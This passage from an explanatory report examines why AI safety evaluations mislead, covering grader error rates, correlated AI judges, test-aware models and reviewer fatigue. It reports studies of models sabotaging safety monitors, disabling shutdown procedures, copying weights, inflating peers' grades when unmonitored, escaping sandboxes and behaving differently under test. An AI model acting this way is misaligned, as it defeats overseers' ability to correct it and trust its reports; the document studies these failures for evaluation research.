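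The model under test may also be running with the wrong settings. Opus 4.6 has a setting for how much effort it puts into a task, and Anthropic found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests at low effort. Low effort also reduced its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 65.4% to 55.1%. Anyone can trace this fault if the harness saves its settings. Shorter output is another clue, because the model produced 40% less output at low effort.

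The best-documented faults are in the harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources, with everything else kept constant. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors, often because the system killed a program that briefly exceeded its memory allowance. With no limits, 0.5% failed this way, and the model's score was six points higher.

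Fewer crashes explain only part of those six points. The score hardly moved until resources reached about three times the recommended level, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. Crashes show up in an error log, but the only sign of the easier test is a different number in a configuration file. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

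In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the same benchmark and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents they tested. The defects therefore matter less to someone choosing between models than to a developer who has to judge whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. On the repaired version, moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that the model had lacked time rather than ability.

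Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked.

Finally, the summariser can lose a finding that every earlier layer got right. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. When the auditor asked one of them to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model stopped the crashes by making the detection functions return nothing. The researchers ran Anthropic's audit on the three saboteurs and two harmless models, then asked a human colleague to say which models were the saboteurs.

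The AI grader flagged the sabotage in almost every transcript where it occurred, but the overall report mentioned it for only one of the three saboteurs. The average scores of the other two looked no worse than those of the harmless models, which also occasionally misbehaved in unrelated ways. A few bad transcripts barely change an average over thousands. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 jump from 0.1 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rises by only 0.004. The human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours, largely by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

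The automated audit would have been enough on its own if the comparison had been with Anthropic's released model, which misbehaved much less than the two harmless models. But averages can also hide how serious the misbehavior is. In an example from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might get a similar score to one that always helps to ruin a friend's birthday party.

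In the sabotage experiment, the evidence was still at the top of a sorted list. A grader that starts to miss failures is harder to detect, because it gives low scores to the transcripts someone needs to read.

### Why counting flags is not enough

The share of transcripts that a grader flags depends on the true failure rate, p, and on the grader's two error rates:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

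The first term covers the real failures that the grader catches, and the second covers the harmless transcripts that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives an estimate of the true failure rate:

p = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

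In a hypothetical example, a grader reviews 10,000 transcripts, 2% of which contain real failures. It catches 80% of those failures and wrongly flags 3% of the other transcripts, for a total of 454 flags. In the next release, the number of flags falls by about a sixth. The table gives two possible reasons.

| | Starting point | Safer model | Blinder grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 1% | 2% |
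| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Real failures | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Real failures flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 294 | 297 | 294 |
| Total flags | 454 | 377 | 374 |
| Real failures not flagged | 40 | 20 | 120 |

The totals of 377 and 374 are indistinguishable in practice, because chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 19. Reading every flagged transcript does not help either, because the readers find 80 real failures among about 375 flags whether the model has become safer or the grader misses more failures.

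The Rogan–Gladen estimate can't settle the matter alone, because it requires the grader's current sensitivity. If that sensitivity has fallen to 40% but the team still assumes 80%, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.96%, and the team announces that failures have halved. With the correct sensitivity, the formula gives 2%.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that people label a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used to measure the grader's errors. They also supply a confidence interval that accounts for the set's limited size. For rare failures, this interval can be wide. In the example above, if people labelled 200 real failures and 1,000 harmless transcripts, the estimate of 2% would have a margin of about 1.5 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because harmless transcripts are so numerous. If the true rate were 3.5% instead of the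 measured 3%, the grader would flag 503 transcripts, and the team would estimate a failure rate of 2.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then labelling more of whichever kind of example narrows the interval most.

Labeling one calibration set and reusing it for every new model works if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them, but they may not be. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well AI graders separated right from wrong answers to exam questions, using sensitivity minus false alarm rate, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler used a shared calibration set to compare the two models, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

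These were exam answers, not safety transcripts, but the same problem could affect a safety audit. If the new model's failures are harder to spot, a grader's sensitivity can halve even though nobody has changed the grader. The grader would still score 80% on the old calibration set.

### How many transcripts people need to read

A random sample of all the transcripts, flagged or not, avoids this problem because the grader does not affect which ones people read. If readers can recognise failures, the share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of p.

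The sample has to be fairly large. In 100 transcripts, readers would expect to find two failures if the failure rate is 2% and one if it is 1%, and even at 2% they would find none about 13% of the time. In 1,000 transcripts, they would expect 20 or 10. Suppose the team decides in advance to accept the improvement only if readers find 12 failures or fewer. If the rate is still 2% and the grader is just missing more failures, the team will wrongly accept the improvement about 4% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 1%, the team will correctly accept it about 80% of the time. Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about a month. If the old rate of 2% is itself an estimate from a sample, the team needs about 1,800 transcripts from each release for similar reliability.

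A team that already reads all the flagged transcripts can use a smaller sample if it draws only from those the grader passed. About 20 of the 9,623 passed transcripts are real failures if the model is safer, compared with about 120 of 9,626 if the grader misses more failures. A random sample of 600 should therefore contain about one failure in the first case and seven or eight in the second. If the team blames the grader whenever it finds four or more, it will be wrong roughly one time in twenty, whichever explanation is true.

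Sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would take about 20,000 transcripts, twice as many as the example has. A sample of 1,000 with no failures rules out only rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A failure rate of 0.3% may be acceptable for sloppy coding but not for help with a biological weapon.

### How often AI graders are wrong

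Some real graders do worse than the one in the example. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an AI grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about harmful content, of which 146 (2.9%) were harmful. The grader missed 76 of these and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones. It therefore flagged about 6% of the total, which made harm look twice as common as it was, even though the grader had missed more than half of the harmful cases. In 63 of the 76 misses, the harmful material was framed as educational or explanatory. This error analysis also came from AI models, two of which sorted the errors into types while a third settled their disagreements.

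Other graders are too strict. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests. In a check of 500 responses, its grader missed three of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained why the request was dangerous or offered a legitimate alternative. With this grader, a model that learned to explain its refusals more fully would look more dangerous.

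Published error rates need checking, because researchers do not always divide by the right number. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its grader missed about one violation in ten. That rate is the 26 misses divided by all 270 responses that human experts had labelled, including harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 194 responses were violations, which makes the miss rate 13%. The paper also reports a false alarm rate of 3.7%, but the rate among harmless responses is about 13%.

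A grader's measured accuracy also depends on which responses people check. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labelled 100 responses that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The grader agreed with them on 93%, and the totals imply that it raised one false alarm and missed 13 harmful responses. It therefore caught 88% of the harmful responses in this sample, but it would catch a smaller share in ordinary use, where responses it calls safe make up much more than half of the total. If it called 900 of 1,000 responses safe and 13% of those were harmful, it would miss 117 harmful responses and catch only 99, or 46%. The paper describes its harm rates as mild underestimates, but under these conditions a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%.

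Replacing the grader can change a result more than replacing the model under test. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 AI graders on conversations between people and AI companions and found false alarm rates from 3% to 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 9%. If those rates held for the 9,800 harmless transcripts in the example, switching from Opus to Sonnet would remove almost 1,400 false flags.

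Changing a grader's prompt can have a similar effect. In the human-rights tests of *UDHRBench* (2026), a grader called Fanar had about twenty misses for every false alarm under one prompt, but only five when the prompt included worked examples. One grader's safety filter made it refuse to judge many of the violations, so they were missing from its results. This fault is easy to find if someone counts the missing scores.

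*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders are also better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If a new model fails less often in blatant ways and more often in subtle ones, the number of flags could fall while the number of failures stays the same.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

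Graders that aren't AI models can also give misleading scores. SWE-bench Verified uses ordinary test scripts to check whether a model's repair to a program works. To create this version in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

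OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Just over a third of the 138 had tests that required details nobody had asked for. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description left out.

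That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, when the best model was failing only 19%. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled when the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description did not mention. Models that could do the work were therefore failing the unfair tests unless they remembered the answer. The two errors partly cancelled out, and the resulting score of about 80% looked plausible.

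OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

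One practical response is to record which layer each repair affects, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers now do with version numbers. They increase the first number when they change the tasks or the agent's working environment, and evaluators must then run the models again. They increase the second when they change the checking, so evaluators can keep the old runs and regrade them. They increase the third when they change only things like documentation, and the old results stand.

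Anthropic deals with the problem differently. It updates its audit's scenarios and grading criteria for each generation of models, then runs older models through the new version alongside the latest one. The comparison still assumes that the grader catches every model's failures equally well, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test.

### When the model reacts to the test

Even if an evaluator holds every other layer constant, evaluation awareness can still change the score.

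Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret for this reason. The company tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

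Suppose, as an extreme illustration, that Mythos 5.2 recognised nine in ten of the scenarios as tests and never broke out in any of those. Its overall rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the scenarios it took to be real. The improvement could be entirely genuine, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least in earlier models. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test and reran its audit. It concluded that test awareness may reduce bad behaviour, but only slightly. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

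Counting how often a model says it suspects a test does not reliably measure how often it recognises one. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell without saying so. A rise in such remarks could mean that a model recognises more tests or only that it comments on them more.

More realistic tests would help. In Petri, the realism classifier and the rewritten scenarios together cut the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47%. But the rewritten scenarios also hid the temptation too well, so the attempt to fix one layer damaged another. A later study from Anthropic's fellows programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. Its measure of how convincingly audits passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly.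 This is mildly reassuring, although most of the audits evidently still looked artificial. Anthropic has since introduced an add-on called Dish, which can run Petri's tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

Experts disagree about how worried to be. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, sees strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of any long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model doesn't need a long-term goal to behave better when it believes it is being watched.

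### Whether AI search makes faults easier to trace

AI arguably makes all these layers easier to inspect. An AI tool can search every transcript, compare the failures and check them against the harness's logs. OpenAI argues that such tools have made flaws in evaluations easier to find than they were a short time ago.

Its audit of SWE-Bench Pro supports the claim. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, while five engineers who also reviewed each flagged task found 249. The agents identified the same broad types of fault as the engineers but overlooked many of the tests that checked too little. The engineers chose such tests as the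 main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

AI search can explain a failure as well as find it. After the main audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about fifty more rounds of investigation. In each round, twenty auditors worked in parallel, then a model read their findings and proposed twenty new questions. The rounds helped to show that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for instructions to make controlled drugs but sometimes complied when the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. An average misuse score would not have revealed this pattern.

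Search has an advantage over grading here because one clear example may be enough to trace a fault, whereas estimating a failure rate means accounting for all of them. Suppose ten transcripts contain the same fault and a search tool has a 40% chance of spotting it in each. If the misses are independent, the tool has a 99% chance of finding the fault at least once. But the misses may not be independent. If all ten transcripts disguise the fault in the same way, the tool may miss all of them, and this is more likely when models share blind spots.

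Search also depends on models leaving evidence. Since publishing *Loss of Oversight* in May, AISI has tracked the properties that make oversight possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

An empty search result therefore raises the same doubt as a fall in flags, because the tool may have become worse at finding what is there. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had picked out, so their count of 249 broken tasks can't include any among the other 445. Somebody would have to review a random sample of those 445 to estimate how many the filter missed.

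## When the evaluator shares the errors of the model it tests

A second AI grader adds little if its errors are correlated with the first one's. If both lack the same knowledge or favour the same writing style, the second will pass many of the failures that the first one passed. A grader can also share errors with the model under test, and it is unlikely to detect a mistake it would have made itself.

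### What a second check adds

Suppose two checkers read every transcript and either of them can flag it. A failure then escapes only if both miss it. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the failures, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss a given failure is

m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the chance of a joint miss when the checkers err independently, and the second adds the misses they have in common. The table applies the formula to 200 real failures, starting with an AI grader that misses 10% of them.

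| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation (r) | Both miss | Failures that escape, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% | 20 |
| AI grader with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 1% | 2 |
| AI grader with correlated errors | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| Person with independent errors | 30% | 0 | 3% | 6 |
| Person with correlated errors | 30% | 0.18 | 5.5% | 11 |

A person who misses three times as many failures as the second AI grader can therefore still be the more useful addition. If the person's errors are fully independent, they are more useful than the correlated grader unless they miss at least 55% of failures.

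This advantage is easy to lose. If the person's misses correlate with the AI's at about 0.18, the person misses 55% of the failures that the AI missed and 27% of those it caught, but their overall miss rate is still 30%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, could easily produce this pattern in a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict first.

### Shared ignorance

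Graders can make the same errors for different reasons. They may lack the knowledge to identify a wrong answer, favour writing that resembles their own, or detect a failure and deliberately report a better score. The evidence is strongest for shared gaps in knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even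 after the researchers allowed for common developers and similar designs.

They then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a shared wrong answer as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an older grader could likewise make a new model look less able than it is.

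Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a finer measure of similarity. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

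It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

The researchers had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

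Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that the models' errors grew more alike as accuracy rose. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the trend.

More recent graders fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, slightly above the 0.5 in the table. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

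On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models averaged 71% accuracy and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote among them was right on 68% of the pairs, so voting did not help. The difficulty of the pairs does not seem to explain the overlap. When the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker models had found each pair, the correlation among frontier models stayed almost the same on the general set and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety set.

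Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

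Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes, which for n judges with an average correlation of r is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, making the overlap slightly worse.

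These studies provide good evidence of shared errors on short tasks with known answers. They don't show that the exact correlations would hold in a safety audit, where a grader may have to follow hundreds of actions and decide whether one of them was deceptive. An average correlation can also hide important failures. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that a subgroup of judges failed together. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the measured correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

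### Favouring familiar work

In 2024, several research teams reported that models preferred their own answers when acting as judges. Newer work has weakened that finding. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and so sometimes pick its own wrong one. To separate this from favouritism, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge choose again.

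On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 34% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even better chance, so the 34% was not evidence that it favoured itself. Gemma 2 9B did favour its own answers on a test of general helpfulness, where it gave its inferior answers an extra 23 percentage points. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

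AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models, with no judge scoring its own output. They compared the support each family's answers received from a judge in the same family with the support from other judges, so that good answers would not be mistaken for evidence of bias. All four families received more support from their own judge, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

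Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word, and the family effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for predictability. They treat this as an association rather than proof of a cause. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training affect how much it favours its own work.

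If a judge can recognize its own answers by their style, removing names won't do much to stop it from favoring them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%.

The bias can be much larger when a model reviews something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions either in a fresh conversation or as part of the model's own earlier turn. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was in its own previous turn. Merely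 telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

That last result makes a test in the Opus 4.6 system card less reassuring. Anthropic gave several Claude models transcripts of agents at work, some of which included unacceptable actions, such as an agent raising its own permissions. It labelled each transcript as coming from Claude or from another company's model, and asked for a safety score from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded that they were Claude. The difference between labels was less than 0.2 points for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, which graded the main audit of Opus 4.6.

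The transcripts came from a model that was not among the graders, so the test could not show whether a grader recognises its own work unprompted, as Anthropic acknowledged. The test measured the effect of a label, which Khullar and colleagues found to be weak, and left out most of the effect of familiar text. A small average difference could also hide a few scores that were far too lenient, as averages hid two of the three saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues.

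Grading in a fresh conversation should remove much of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, and it takes almost no extra effort. Familiarity is harder to remove, but its measured effect is usually a few percentage points. For graders that already share half their errors, familiarity is probably a smaller problem than the shared errors.

### Deliberate leniency

A grader could also recognise a failure and choose to hide it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) placed models in scenarios where doing the assigned task would harm another model, for example by leading to its shutdown. Every model they tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to. The models introduced errors into their answers, disabled shutdown procedures or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that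 make up a trained model) elsewhere.

In some of the scenarios described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model graded its peers. In some cases, it scored them accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and altered the scores when it thought they were not.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, confirmed with five of the models that the behaviour occurs and is stronger when the two models have worked well together. But the models protected a human employee at risk of dismissal about as much as an AI at risk of shutdown. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems.

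Researchers have good evidence that models can behave this way in constructed scenarios, but very little evidence that this behaviour distorts ordinary grading. A typical grader sees a transcript and a rubric but isn't told what will happen to the model if it scores badly, and developers can continue to withhold that information. The possibility still deserves attention because it would defeat the normal way of checking a grader, which is to test it on transcripts that people have already labelled. That test reveals ignorance, but a grader that is lenient only when it believes nobody is watching could pass it and still hide failures in real use.

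### Agents that leave the checking to others

Even an unbiased AI agent may check less carefully when it is part of a team. Social psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models.

In their main experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for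 the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they noticed the missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, because each agent tended to stay within its own assignment. Across all the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

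Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close it, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for overall safety and allowed to change any file.

There are reasons to be cautious about the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have led it to find more neglect in the bad runs. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring a quotation from the transcript for every label. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gaps less well in another experiment, where agents built a news recommender and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, at 3 points.

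These agents were building software rather than evaluating other models, but the finding matters for audits in which several agents share the work. The joint-miss formula uses a fixed miss rate for each checker. Suppose two graders would each miss 10% of failures when working alone, but 20% when each leaves part of the checking to the other. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of failures get past both graders, compared with 10% for one grader working alone.

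### A grader from another developer

A common remedy is to use a grader from a different company. This should reduce favouritism towards a model's own family, but it does surprisingly little about gaps in knowledge that models share. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Kohli found a small benefit, with correlations of 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. If two graders each miss 10%, that difference would lower the share they both miss only from 4.9% to 4.5%. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation.

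Company names are a poor guide to how different two models are. Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Adding a weaker model as a second grader may catch more failures than adding another frontier model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones. By the formula, if a frontier grader misses 10% of failures, adding a weak grader that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave 4.4% undetected. Adding a frontier grader from another company, with the same 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.42, would leave 4.8%. The weak grader would probably also raise many more false alarms, which somebody would have to read.

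In actual votes, adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety test. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3% on the general test, so the extra independence did not always make up for the weaker models' mistakes.

### Whether people are any more independent

Human reviewers share blind spots too, so several reviewers do not amount to several independent checks. Three engineers examined each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, yet about 16% of those they kept later turned out to be faulty.

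Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the language tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models. But the comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answer. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would have counted as correct, and any model that avoided it would have counted as wrong.

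None of these studies directly measured the correlation between a person's errors and the AI grader's, which is the important figure for oversight. It is unlikely to be zero. Kohli's models tended to disagree with one another on the same items that divided people, so people and models probably find some of the same cases difficult. But when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, engineers found many inadequate tests that AI agents had overlooked, which suggests that the engineers' errors differed from the agents' in at least one useful way.

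A team can tolerate more correlation if its reviewer is better. The human reviewer in the table, who misses 30% of failures, loses the advantage over a second AI grader at a correlation of 0.18. An expert who misses 15% would keep that advantage up to a correlation of about 0.37.

A team can measure the correlation between a person's errors and an AI grader's by giving both the same known failures, without letting either see the other's verdict. Ideally, the team should plant some of these failures, because a set of only failures that somebody had already caught would make the two look more independent than they are.

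## Why human reviewers miss errors they are there to catch

The joint-miss formula assumes that a human reviewer has a fixed miss rate, such as 30%, but a real reviewer's miss rate changes with the circumstances. An expert who catches most failures early in the day may catch far fewer after approving two hundred harmless items, or after seeing the AI grader's verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies decades of research on automation to people who supervise AI agents, but reports no new experiment. It argues that long periods of supervision wear down the abilities that supervision requires, so even a well-qualified reviewer can end up approving things without judging them.

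### How a competent reviewer stops checking

An agent produces far more than its supervisor can read, and it keeps producing more while the supervisor reads. Supervisors often have their own work to finish, because the person approving a coding agent's actions is usually the one who wants the code.

Many agents ask for permission before a risky step. People who receive these requests all day stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks 200 times in a day and one request is dangerous. Someone who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time. Someone who reads every request can do only half a percentage point better, and gets much less done. On most days, the first person sees no sign that they have stopped reviewing. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt".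 Each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, and severe failures are too rare to correct that reliance. The idea is consistent with the example above, but it is a concept, not a measurement.

Filtering gives reviewers fewer items to check, but they can still miss errors. If only one flagged transcript in twelve contains a real failure, a reviewer soon learns that flags are usually wrong and may dismiss the correct ones. Something like this may have happened when Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

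Automation bias can make a reviewer act on a wrong flag or, more seriously in an evaluation, pass a bad transcript because the grader passed it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people also sometimes trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override correct output. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore replace one kind of mistake with the other.

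Anchoring is a related bias that affects people who do look at the evidence. They are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who would have given a transcript 7 out of 10 for risk might give it 4 after seeing the grader's score of 2. The two scores then look like partial agreement between independent judges, even though the grader's score influenced the reviewer's.

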